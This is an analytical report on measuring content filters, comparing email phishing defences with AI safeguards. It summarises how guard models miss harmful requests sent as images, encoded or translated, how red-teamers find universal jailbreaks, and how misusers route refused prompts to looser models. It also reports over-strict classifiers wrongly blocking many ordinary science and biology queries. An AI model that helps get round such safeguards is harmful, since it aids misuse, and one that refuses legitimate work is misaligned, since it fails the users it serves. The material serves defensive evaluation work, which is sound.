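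A tester should record scores as well as verdicts wherever the service returns them. If rewording lowers a post's score from 0.52 to 0.48, the classifier still detects most of what it detected before, and a slightly lower threshold may fix the miss. No sensible threshold would catch a post whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.02.

### Text inside a picture

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, gave three guards 100 harmful requests as typed text and again as pictures of plain text. The two text-only guards blocked 100 and 81 of the typed requests but none of the pictures. The third, which also accepts images, blocked 99 in each form.

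The text-only guards never received the pictures. The test software gave them only a fixed sentence that told the model to answer the question in the image, so they also blocked none of the 200 harmless requests that the researchers presented as pictures. Better training on text would not help, because the guard needs OCR or the ability to process images.

The guard that blocked every harmful request in typed text also blocked 78 of 100 harmless requests, which the researchers had chosen because they were hard to tell from harmful ones. The guard that caught 81 harmful requests blocked only about 10 of the harmless ones. The counts for harmless requests follow from the difference that Zhang and colleagues report between the shares of harmful and harmless requests each guard blocked.

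When a guard misses a picture, the consequences depend partly on the model that receives it. Zhang and colleagues tested one model that refused most of the requests even with no guard. Another gave harmful answers to 60% of the pictures with no guard, 59% and 61% with the text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that accepts images.

A classifier that can read the words in a picture may still fail to combine them with the rest of the image. "You'll fit right in here" is friendly over a photo of a party but insulting over a photo of a rubbish dump, even though neither the words nor the dump photo would break a rule alone. OCR can't solve this because it extracts only the words.

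Facebook researchers built the Hateful Memes benchmark in 2020. For many of the hateful memes, they made a harmless counterpart by changing only the picture or only the caption. This reverses the usual paired test because the meaning changes while most of the form stays the same, so a good classifier should label the two memes differently. People classified 84.7% of the memes correctly, compared with 64.7% for the best model in the original study.

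Other image tests measure only whether moderation software can read the text in a picture. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) turned toxic text into pictures in 21 ways and assumed that the software should give each picture the same verdict as the text. That assumption is reasonable if the background adds nothing to the meaning, but it would be wrong for most memes.

To separate the two failures, a tester can submit the same words in three forms.

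| Typed words | Words on a plain background | Words over the photograph | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Passed | Passed | The classifier does not read text in images, or does not apply this rule to images |
| Flagged | Flagged | Passed | The photograph makes the words hard to read or distracts the classifier |
| Passed, correctly | Passed, correctly | Passed, although the whole is disallowed | The classifier does not combine the words with the photograph |

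The first row could reflect either a failure of OCR or a documented limit of the classifier, because some classifiers, including OpenAI's moderation model, do not check images for every category of harm. A tester who overlooks this limit could wrongly blame OCR.

### What newer models have changed

Several of these results come from models that newer ones have overtaken. The 64.7% accuracy on Hateful Memes is from 2020, when models that process images and text were far weaker than today's. Achara and Chhabra tested a text-only version of OpenAI's moderation model that predates the current one. Hartmann and colleagues ran their audit in 2024. The test designs are still useful, but finding out how these services perform today would require running the tests again.

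The most recent evidence suggests the strongest models are now much less sensitive to form. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, from October 2026, Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote 58 user requests in six English styles and translated them into five languages. They ran 19 guards on 1,220 actions that agents had proposed in response. For general-purpose models, English rewording raised the rate of flipped verdicts by at most 1.4 points over the placebo. The four guards built specifically to judge agents were less stable, with average increases of 1.3 to 3.5 points.

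Translation had a larger effect, mainly on small models. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the average flip rate above the placebo rose from 1.5 points for French to 4.4 points for Amharic. The error rates of the most advanced models changed by at most about one point.

These figures are not comparable with the label flip rates in *Guarding the Meaning*. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text that the guard had to judge, and counted an answer as flipped if the label changed for any of its paraphrases. Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded only the user's request and left the action that the guard had to judge unchanged. One of the strongest guards gave identical verdicts even when they removed the request, so rewording it could hardly have affected that guard. A guard that ignores part of its input will give the same verdict when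 a tester changes that part, whether or not it understands the meaning.

*ToolRosetta* is better evidence on this point because the action itself changed form in that study. The most advanced models' error rates moved by no more than 3.4 points, while those of most specialised guards changed a great deal. A classifier that screens every message has to be fast and cheap, which favours small models, so an auditor can't assume that the classifier in front of an advanced model is as robust as the model itself.

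### The same test on email

A paired test of reworded phishing emails must hold more constant than a test of reworded prompts, because an email filter also checks the sender, headers and links. With these the same in both versions, rewording will probably flip the filter's verdict less often than that of a classifier that checks only text. A low flip rate in email could therefore mean that the filter recognizes the same content in new wording or that it barely relies on wording. Repeating the test with a trusted sender and a harmless link would help distinguish these explanations.

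SpamAssassin is easy to test this way because it runs on the tester's own computer and lists the rules each message matched, so the tester can see which rules stopped matching after the rewording. Commercial filters are harder for an outsider to test, though a large email platform can run a paired check on its own system. The filter may learn from the first version and block the second because the two are similar. To guard against this, the tester can send the two versions to separate accounts in random order and include some unchanged copies as controls.

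Encoding is the simplest change to test because it is exactly reversible. Dalmiere and colleagues could score each of their 386 emails with and without Base64. SpamAssassin decodes the text first, so the two scores should be almost the same, apart from any points it adds for the encoding itself. If they are, the nearly two-point gap in the regression came from something else about the emails that originally used Base64.

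## What a missed message means when there are several defences

A paired test shows whether a change of form flips one filter's verdict. It does not show whether the content reaches its recipient, because email systems and many AI services apply several checks. The component miss rate is the share of disallowed items that one check misses, and the system miss rate is the share that gets past all the checks.

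Suppose a text filter and a link check each miss 10% of phishing emails. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of the emails get past both (0.10 × 0.10), but if they miss exactly the same emails, 10% do. Suppose phishers then start hiding words, and the text filter's miss rate rises to 60%. If the misses are still unrelated, the share that gets past both rises from 1% to 6%. A test of the text filter alone would show a 60% miss rate, although the whole system still stops 94% of phishing emails.

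### A search for hidden instructions that found phishing

In September 2026, Microsoft described a case where the two rates probably differed greatly. Its researchers looked for prompt injection in email by searching for characters from a little-used part of Unicode, the standard list of text characters. Most programs don't display these characters, but an AI model that receives the raw text can read them, so an attacker can use them to hide instructions from people.

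The first search rule matched any email containing such a character. It kept matching legitimate messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After the researchers excluded those emojis, most of the remaining matches came from security products, mailbox providers and people testing the technique.

The rule matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. The researchers read a sample and found no instructions to an AI model. The messages offered business loans and credit, and the invisible characters split words a filter might look for, such as "funding".

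February 8 was a Sunday, and the campaign later went almost silent every weekend, so those two days alone are a poor comparison. But the rule had also matched few messages on the preceding weekdays, so the jump was real. Weekday volume peaked at 2.37 million on February 26, fell by about 80% by late March, and dropped sharply after May 15.

Those dates apply only to the use of invisible characters. The security company Fortra had documented the same campaign earlier, without those characters, and the campaign continued after the sender largely stopped using them. Anyone who tracked only the rule's hits would have concluded in May that the phishing had nearly ended.

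The characters became a useful warning sign because they are rare in ordinary mail. Most of the rule's hits before February 9 were harmless, but the loan campaign accounted for about 96% of hits over the period Microsoft measured. The rule's reliability therefore depends on how many phishers are using the technique at the time.

Microsoft advises administrators to strip invisible characters before matching text and to treat their presence as suspicious. A filter has to record the characters before it strips them, because it can't detect them afterwards.

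### What the 99% figure covers

According to Microsoft, layers that did not depend on the invisible characters flagged over 99% of the messages. These layers included checks on the reputation of the sender, network address and links, and models trained to detect spam and phishing. Microsoft's filter can also take a picture of a message and run OCR on it.

This is good evidence that the technique alone was not enough to get most of the messages through, but it isn't evidence that the technique had no effect on any filter. Microsoft doesn't publish a verdict for each layer, so a text model could have missed most of the messages while a check of the sender's reputation caught them. A paired test of the text model would settle whether the technique affected it.

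The remaining share, under 1%, doesn't tell us how much phishing was delivered either. The rule for the characters may have caught some of those messages, and "flagged" doesn't necessarily mean blocked before delivery. But even a small share matters at this volume, since 1% of the messages on the busiest day would be about 23,700.

Figures for a second line of defence are also easy to misread. Microsoft (2026) compared email security products and found that those added on top of its own raised the catch of malicious mail by an average of only 0.13% between February and April. That figure counts only what the first product missed. If two filters each catch 90 of 100 phishing emails, and 85 of those are the same, whichever runs second adds only five, although the two are equally good.

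In the same comparison, Microsoft's product accounted for about 96% of the malicious mail removed after delivery. Like Meta's proactive rate, this figure leaves out whatever nobody caught. Check Point's *Prevention Before the Inbox* objects that the comparison represents Check Point's product poorly, since that product works before delivery. Both companies have products to sell, but the objection is sound in principle, because a product that blocks phishing early has less to remove later.

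### The sending platform's statement

The loan emails went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email marketing service. The service replaces links with addresses on its own tracking domains, which made the messages look somewhat more like ordinary marketing. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it had tested invisible characters on its content moderation systems, and that messages containing them got the same verdicts as the same messages without them. It also treats heavy use of the characters as suspicious.

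The test sounds paired, and the result may well be correct. But the statement doesn't give the verdicts, and a system that allowed every message would get the same result. Millions of these emails left the platform, so its defences as a whole missed many of them, whether or not the characters helped.

ActiveCampaign also doesn't disclose how many messages it tested, whether it tested them before or after the campaign, or how far the scores moved, which would matter for borderline messages.

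### How quickly techniques come and go

A researcher sampling mail in January would have found almost none of this technique, but by late February it was in millions of messages. It was still a small part of all phishing. Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, or about 92 million a day, so the campaign's busiest day equalled about 2.6% of the daily average.

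The use of other techniques changed almost as fast. Microsoft counted 7.6 million phishing emails with QR codes in January and 18.7 million in March. By June the number had fallen to 8.3 million, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) for the second quarter. QR codes placed in the body of an email, rather than in an attachment, accounted for 5% of QR code attacks in March and almost none from April to June.

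Shares should be reported with counts, because when the total is falling, a share can rise much faster than the number of attacks behind it. Phishing attacks using pages that make visitors pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, fell from 11.9 million in March to 2.2 million in June. Between April and June, the share of these attacks delivered by SVG files, a type of image file, rose from 5% to 26%, but the number delivered this way rose only from about 410,000 to 570,000. Over the same period, the share delivered by PDF files fell from 63% to 22%.

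A technique can also decline for reasons unrelated to filters. In early March, Microsoft and Europol disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out phishing pages. Its share of phishing sites behind a CAPTCHA fell from 41% in March to 12% in June. If its share of the attacks was similar, Tycoon2FA accounts for a little under half of the drop in CAPTCHA attacks. The decline may not have lasted, since Microsoft found in its third-quarter report that CAPTCHA phishing had recovered, while QR code phishing had declined.

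Pu and Webb noticed such turnover in 2006, when they tracked the share of spam that matched each of 495 SpamAssassin rules from month to month. Irwin and Friedman report in *Spam Construction Trends* that Pu and Webb classed 236 of the rules as extinct because matches had fallen to zero or nearly zero. Another 64 kept matching a steady share of spam to the end, and the remaining 195 had a mixed or highly variable pattern.

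Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's analysis on 169,274 spam emails from 2003 to 2007 and classed 51% of the rules as extinct. The two results agree less closely than they seem to. Pu and Webb hadn't published how they sorted the rules, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own method, which also classed rules that hardly ever matched anything as extinct.

When a rule stops matching messages, the technique it was written to catch may still be in use. In 2021, Microsoft charted a steady rise in two invisible characters that phishers used to break up words. The 2026 campaign did the same thing with different characters, and a rule that looked only for the older two could have missed it. Dalmiere and colleagues' prevalence figures, drawn from 386 emails, date from 2024 and may no longer hold, but the ten broad classes are likely to last longer than any specific form.

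### The layers around an AI model

An AI company can stop a disallowed request at several points. A classifier may block the prompt, the model may refuse to answer, and another classifier may stop the answer. The company may also find the exchange in its logs later and close the account. A miss by the prompt classifier therefore means only that the prompt reached the model.

The model's refusal is roughly like what happens in email when an employee, who may recognise a phishing message, ignores it. In both cases the recipient is also a defence. But a company can train its model to refuse and measure the result, while employees get tired and vary in how well they spot phishing.

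Suppose a user submits 1,000 disallowed prompts in plain words. The input classifier misses 100, the model answers 30 of those, and the output classifier lets 3 answers through. The user then encodes the same prompts. The input classifier now misses 600, and the model answers 120 of those. The answers are still in plain words, so the output classifier catches nine in ten, as before, and lets 12 through. The input classifier's miss rate has risen from 10% to 60%, and the whole system's miss rate has risen from 0.3% to 1.2%.

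The result would be much worse if the answers were disguised too. If the output classifier missed 90% of them, 108 answers would reach the user, and the system miss rate would be 10.8%. A change of form that defeats several layers together is therefore more concerning than one that defeats a single layer.

Account review comes too late to stop the user from seeing the answer. An email system can remove a delivered message before the recipient opens it, but an AI user often reads the answer as the model writes it. Review can still limit what the user does next. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to manage malicious activity. Anthropic also charges for some requests that its classifiers block, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

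### What developers have published

*Exstill* (2026) summarises an early test of two Anthropic classifiers, one that screened prompts and one that screened answers. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded when the classifiers were added. The classifiers stopped about 95% of the attempts that the model would have answered. They also increased refusals of real users' queries by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

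In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four later arrangements at Anthropic. The second replaced the separate classifiers with one that classifies the answer together with the prompt, since some disguised answers make sense only in context. The third screened everything with a classifier that needs little compute and sent about 10% of the traffic to a stronger one. The fourth started with a probe, a very small classifier that uses the model's internal activity as input instead of the text. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a text classifier, and the final decision combined both scores.

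Paid testers tried to get the systems to answer eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a jailbreak as serious if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Cost relative to the first | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
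| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is very large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Results also depend on who does the testing. No paid tester found a jailbreak that got the third system to answer all eight questions in nearly full detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

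These counts measure the whole system, including the model's own refusals and the quality of its answers. They are not miss rates, because the denominator is every attempt the testers made, and one serious jailbreak could work on many prompts.

The refusal figures need similar caution. The 0.050% rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the classifiers ran in the background. It is the share of all queries the system would have refused, rightly or wrongly, so false refusals can't have exceeded 500 per million queries. The rate is far below the 0.38% from the earlier test, but the first system in the table already refused only 0.073%.

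The probe helped partly because it made different mistakes from the text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also worked better than combining the two text classifiers. This difference may matter especially for encoded text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a finding that probes are a stronger defence than language models against enciphered content. A plausible reason is that a probe has access to information the receiving model has extracted from the text.

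Other developers have published costs. *Exstill* reports that Google's probe refers about 8% of traffic to a larger model and performs better than that model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Anthropic estimates that its newer system adds about 1% to computing costs. OpenAI reports a significant cost for monitoring GPT-6 Astra whenever the model uses tools, but the monitor looks for misbehaviour by the model and is not a content classifier.

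### Newer figures on false alarms

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the classifiers deliberately strict. A flagged request usually goes to a weaker model instead of being refused, so a user flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one, and an attacker gets less help. Anthropic said at the launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

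That average hides large differences between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent tests affected by the safeguards. If the testers counted every blocked question as wrong, the classifiers blocked about 40% of them. A science student could therefore get far more false alarms than the average user.

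In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The company had originally blocked almost all biology queries, so there was room for a large reduction. It says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests, but it gives no miss rate. Without one, an outsider can't tell how much of the reduction came from distinguishing harmful requests more accurately and how much from applying a looser threshold.

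### Email evidence that a content classifier lacks

Several of the layers that caught the loan emails did not depend on the meaning of the text. Over two weeks that Microsoft measured, about 92% of the campaign's volume came from a single block of network addresses. The sender domains recombined a small set of words such as "capital", "boost" and "funding". A phisher can hide a word from a text filter and still leave this evidence in place.

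A classifier that receives only the text of a prompt cannot check who sent it. The company that runs the service may know how old the account is, how the user pays and what else they have asked, but that information helps only if another layer uses it. A developer who sends text to an outside moderation service may not pass on any of this information.

Links are an even larger difference. Most phishing has to take the victim to a page that the phisher controls, and a filter can examine that page's address and content even if the phisher disguises the email's wording well. Microsoft found that 78% of email threats in the first quarter relied on links. A prompt that asks for disallowed information doesn't need a link, because the model returns the answer in the same conversation. Social media platforms fall in between, because they know which account made a post and some posts contain links.

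Email fraud that only asks for a reply is closer to the AI case. Microsoft reported that on June 1, 2026, one sender reached more than 67,000 people in under three hours with messages that contained no malicious link or attachment. The messages also passed the standard checks on the sender's domain. In the second quarter, about 90% of the opening messages in this kind of fraud were as general as "Are you at your desk?", which gives a text filter almost no evidence of fraud. A mail provider could still see thousands of similar messages arriving from one source, but a classifier that judges one prompt at a time could not.

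## What the people evading each kind of filter want

The same miss rate can stop one adversary but barely slow another, depending on what they want. Someone who sends a million phishing emails doesn't care which ones arrive, while someone who wants one disallowed answer from an AI model may need only one miss. The table compares five kinds of people who try to get content past filters. Its entries describe typical cases.

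| Adversary | Goal | Cost per attempt | Feedback | Penalty for failing | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk phisher | Money or passwords from anyone | A tiny fraction of a cent | Slow and partial | Loses a domain or sending address | Many deliveries for each victim |
| Targeted phisher | Access to a particular organisation | Often hours of research | Partial: a victim responds or doesn't | May alert the target | One or a few victims |
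| Person posting banned content | An audience | Minutes | Fairly clear: the post stays up or disappears | Loses the post or account | Enough posts to reach the audience |
| Person seeking disallowed output | An answer or a finished piece of work | Seconds or minutes | Immediate | May lose the account | One answer, or hundreds for a long project |
| Paid tester | Payment for finding a failure | Working time, often paid | Immediate, sometimes with scores | Usually none | Whatever the contract rewards |

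An AI user sees the answer or the refusal within seconds, but a spammer may not know what happened to a message. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Each computer reported which emails the receiving mail servers had accepted. Gmail accepted many of them and then put them in the junk folder, so anyone relying on the reports would have overestimated how many reached an inbox. A spammer can get better information by opening test accounts, as the researchers did.

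### One miss rate, two meanings

Suppose a filter misses 1% of disallowed items. A phisher who sends a million emails can expect about 10,000 deliveries. Now suppose one person wants a single disallowed answer and makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

If the miss rate falls to 0.1%, the phisher gets about 1,000 deliveries and the other person's chance drops to about 10%. Both can make up the difference by trying ten times as often. Whether they will depends on how much effort or money each attempt takes and how much they want the result.

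The number of successes an attacker needs matters just as much. Someone who needs five separate answers and has 100 attempts in total has only a 0.3% chance of getting them all. But if the first success reveals a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any request, one success is enough and the chance is close to 63% again.

### When attempts are not independent

The phisher's average number of deliveries does not depend on whether the filter's misses are independent. If the filter treats every copy of an email alike, a 1% miss rate could mean that one campaign in 100 arrives in full and the other 99 don't arrive at all. The average is still 10,000 deliveries per million emails.

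The 63% figure is much more fragile. If a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, sending one prompt 100 times leaves the chance of success at 1%. More attempts also don't help if the classifier reliably blocks 99% of topics and reliably misses the rest, since a user who wants an answer on a blocked topic will never get it.

Learning has the opposite effect. Suppose a user's chance of evading the classifier starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, as they find out what it blocks. Their chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 43%, compared with 10% if they learned nothing.

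Users also learn from each other. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models the risk from people who each spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI model's help. Its basic model treats these attempts as independent. The paper simulates the release of a universal jailbreak separately, because it would weaken the safeguard for everybody at once.

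### What bans and limits change

Suppose an AI company gives each blocked attempt a 10% chance of getting the user banned. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the user has about a 9% chance of succeeding before the ban, compared with 63% for 100 unrestricted attempts. But a user who can open ten accounts in turn has about a 62% chance. The ban's effect therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to replace an account. The ban achieves little if that takes a minute, but many people will give up if it takes a day and a new identity document.

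Clymer and colleagues propose measuring how much bans slow attackers down. The company tells its paid testers when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to get a new account to their total time. It doesn't actually ban them, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for weaknesses. A second team estimates how long getting a new account takes by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the testers can't use, such as buying stolen identities.

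A rate limit gives the company time to act. At ten prompts a day, 100 attempts take ten days. If a reviewer closes the account after two days, the user has made 20 attempts, with an 18% chance that at least one succeeded.

Real users do get around account controls. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a reseller that gave virologists access to Claude from a region where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. The reseller later took prompts that Claude had refused and sent them to models with looser safeguards. A refusal may therefore only move an attempt elsewhere, and we can't tell from one company's miss rate whether the user eventually got the answer.

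### How little a spam email earns

Kanich and colleagues also measured what spam was worth. They changed the links in some of Storm's emails so they led to harmless copies of the advertised websites, then counted the people who tried to buy something. Over 26 days, almost 350 million emails for an online pharmacy produced 28 attempted purchases. Those sales would have brought in $2,731.88, about $7.80 per million emails.

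At the time, paying someone else to send spam reportedly cost just under $80 per million emails, and a seller working on commission would have kept only about half of the revenue. Sending would have had to be about 20 times cheaper for the campaign to break even. Since Storm kept sending the emails, Kanich and colleagues suspect that its owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves at a much lower cost. The researchers controlled only about 1.5% of the network, and they estimate that the whole campaign brought in around $7,000 a day.

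An imperfect filter can still make spam unprofitable because spammers' margins are so thin. Suppose a campaign costs $5 per million emails and earns $7.80. If the filter's miss rate falls from 1% to 0.6%, revenue falls to about $4.70 and the campaign loses money. A technique that raises the miss rate slightly could likewise make a failing campaign profitable, so even small effects on a bulk filter are worth measuring.

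The figures come from one network in 2008, and Kanich and colleagues strongly caution against applying their rates to other campaigns. Phishing has different economics, because a stolen password can be worth far more than the commission on a box of pills.

### Why a scammer might want fewer replies

A delivered email can also cost a scammer money. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Herley points out that attackers have false positives too, people who take up the scammer's effort but never pay. The rarer real victims are, the harder it is to profit, because the scammer spends more on false positives.

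Suppose one recipient in 10,000 would eventually send $2,000, and the scammer spends $20 worth of time on each person who replies. A believable story draws 100 replies from 10,000 people, including the one victim, and handling them costs $2,000, so the scammer makes nothing. A far-fetched story draws only five replies, including the victim, so the scammer makes $1,900. If victims were ten times as rare, the far-fetched story would draw 50 replies for each victim. The scammer would then make $1,000 per victim with that story and lose $18,000 per victim with the believable one.

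This would explain why some scam emails are so implausible. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may just be copying a familiar, easy format, and most of them may fail. The evidence can't settle which explanation is right, but handling replies takes effort either way. A count of delivered emails can therefore overstate how well a scam is doing, especially if most readers would never have paid.

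Unlike a phisher, someone who wants an answer from an AI model has no victims to select. They can usually judge the answer themselves, and there is no fixed point at which another attempt stops being worthwhile. A curious user may give up after two refusals, while a person with a strong motive may continue for months.

### Is the contrast between email and AI misuse real?

There are large exceptions both to the idea that email is a problem of volume and to the idea that AI misuse is a problem of determined individuals.

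Targeted phishing is the main exception in email, and the attacks that Boulila and colleagues studied mostly seem to have been small. Suppose a phisher writes to 50 employees of one company, each email has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, and one in ten employees who receive it gives up a password. The phisher has about a 39% chance of reaching at least one inbox and about a 5% chance of getting at least one password. A phisher who can try again every month is in a similar position to the AI user with 100 attempts.

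Some of these phishers are also highly adaptive. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that is very different from a spammer who earns $7.80 per million emails. The group used Claude to research and register domains, send phishing emails and watch for successful break-ins. When security products detected its malicious software, its AI agents reworked the software until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

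AI misuse includes a lot of ordinary fraud. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had banned accounts linked to scams in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations. The users ran romance, fake investment and police impersonation scams. Scammers like these face the AI company's filter first, then the filter of the mail service or platform where they contact victims.

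Determined AI users often need many successes, too. Anthropic found a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Its safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group's one known test flight appears to have failed. In a project like this, getting a single prompt past the safeguards achieves very little. Blocked requests slow the work down, and a ban partway through sets the user back more than it would someone who wants one answer. However, this group had already built simulation tools that didn't depend on Claude by the time Anthropic banned it.

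Other cases barely involve disallowed content. A buyer in Moscow used Claude to obtain goods with military uses through other countries, but Anthropic notes that each request, such as one for a supplier's price, looked ordinary on its own. A classifier that judged one prompt at a time could correctly pass most of them under its own policy.

People who post content may also get past the filter but fail to reach much of an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate operation, built around a supposed institute in Israel, that appears to have reached relatively few people. In a later case, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operatives set up a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of what it published was original work by local employees who apparently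 didn't know who was behind the centre. The deception was about who ran it, which can't be determined from the text by a classifier.

Technical skill is a poor guide to which AI users are dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored the risk of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Technical sophistication correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

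Like other company threat reports, these describe selected cases, so they can't show how common each kind of adversary is. But they are good evidence that each kind exists, which is enough to rule out a simple division between email and AI.

### The case for testing against observed attackers

When adversaries differ this much, a tester has to decide which one to imitate. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues for starting with what attackers are known to do. Many academic attacks find the most effective change to an input by using gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change a model's score. Apruzzese and colleagues say real attackers mostly use simple tactics.

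They looked for counterexamples in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, and found none. They then obtained about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that a commercial phishing detector had been unsure about. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Some of the others used simple tricks known for decades. The loan emails that Microsoft traced in 2026 fit the same pattern, since they used the old trick of breaking up words with invisible characters.

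The argument is mainly economic. Attackers use whichever working method takes the least time and money, and defenders have limited time and money too. If a company spends a year protecting its filter against an attack that nobody uses, easier attacks keep getting through. Apruzzese and colleagues think most real attackers have limited knowledge, so even a defence that stops only those attackers is valuable.

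Attackers also know less than researchers often assume. Facebook's spam detection has several layers and responds with a delay, so a spammer may not know what triggered it. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compared the assumptions behind six kinds of academic attack with the answers of 271 practitioners. All six could apply in practice, but researchers often gave the attacker information that few real attackers would have. For systems that detect network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients.

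Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) point out in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that current methods for making a model robust are expensive and reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. They argue that most applications have no immediate need for these methods, because an attack is unlikely or because something other than a better model would stop it more cheaply. They accept that some applications do need robust models.

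Apruzzese and colleagues examined pages that the phishing detector had classified with low confidence, so their sample would not have included a phishing page that it confidently classified as legitimate. They acknowledge that real attackers might be using gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

### The case for testing against an adaptive adversary

The opposing argument is that attackers' past behaviour reflects the defences they faced. If they use simple tricks, it is because those tricks still work. Once a new filter stops them, a different method becomes the easiest, and records of old attacks can't show which one it will be. The history of spam supports this argument. According to Kanich and colleagues, spammers started using networks of hijacked computers in response to lists of blocked addresses, and started making every message different in response to content filters.

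*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats resistance to attacks that ignore the defence as a bare minimum. It asks evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and designs an attack for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied this standard to 12 published defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations of most of the 12 had found attack success rates near zero because they reused a fixed list of old attacks.

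The costs that keep attackers' methods simple can also fall. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. The Russian espionage group used AI agents for much of that kind of engineering, so an attack that was too expensive to worry about in 2022 may be routine a few years later.

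This standard has its own weakness, since it can fail every defence without showing which one is better. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, and say they aren't studying how hard each defence is to break. They also tested each defence in isolation. A safeguard that takes an hour to break and one that takes a skilled team a month would both count as broken, although the second would stop far more people.

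The two positions are closer than the argument about gradients suggests, because an attacker can also adapt by guessing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that trial and error could replace gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves describe a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, in which the teams that finished first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first. Counting queries would therefore miss much of the time an attack took.

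### Where the severity of harm decides

Suppose an unforeseen technique gets 100,000 extra spam emails past a filter, and each wastes five cents' worth of somebody's time. The loss is $5,000, and the operator can study the emails and repair the filter. When harm comes in small amounts like this, observed attacks are the better basis for a test, because the operator can tolerate the mistakes and has many to learn from.

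Suppose instead that one success could cause $10 billion of damage. Even if the chance of that is only one in 1,000 each year, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and nobody can repair the safeguard in time to prevent the first disaster. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety, because ten years without an event is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about one every three years. The case for an adaptive tester is therefore much stronger when the harm is this severe, even if no one has yet seen an adaptive attacker.

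Speed matters as well as size. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk exceeds the company's limit about three months after a universal jailbreak appears, because a beginner needs a long time to carry out a harmful project. A company that fixes the problem or restricts access within a month would act in time. The three-month figure depends on example values the researchers chose. They say their argument is difficult to make where a few requests could cause great harm, and that a month would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause that harm within days.

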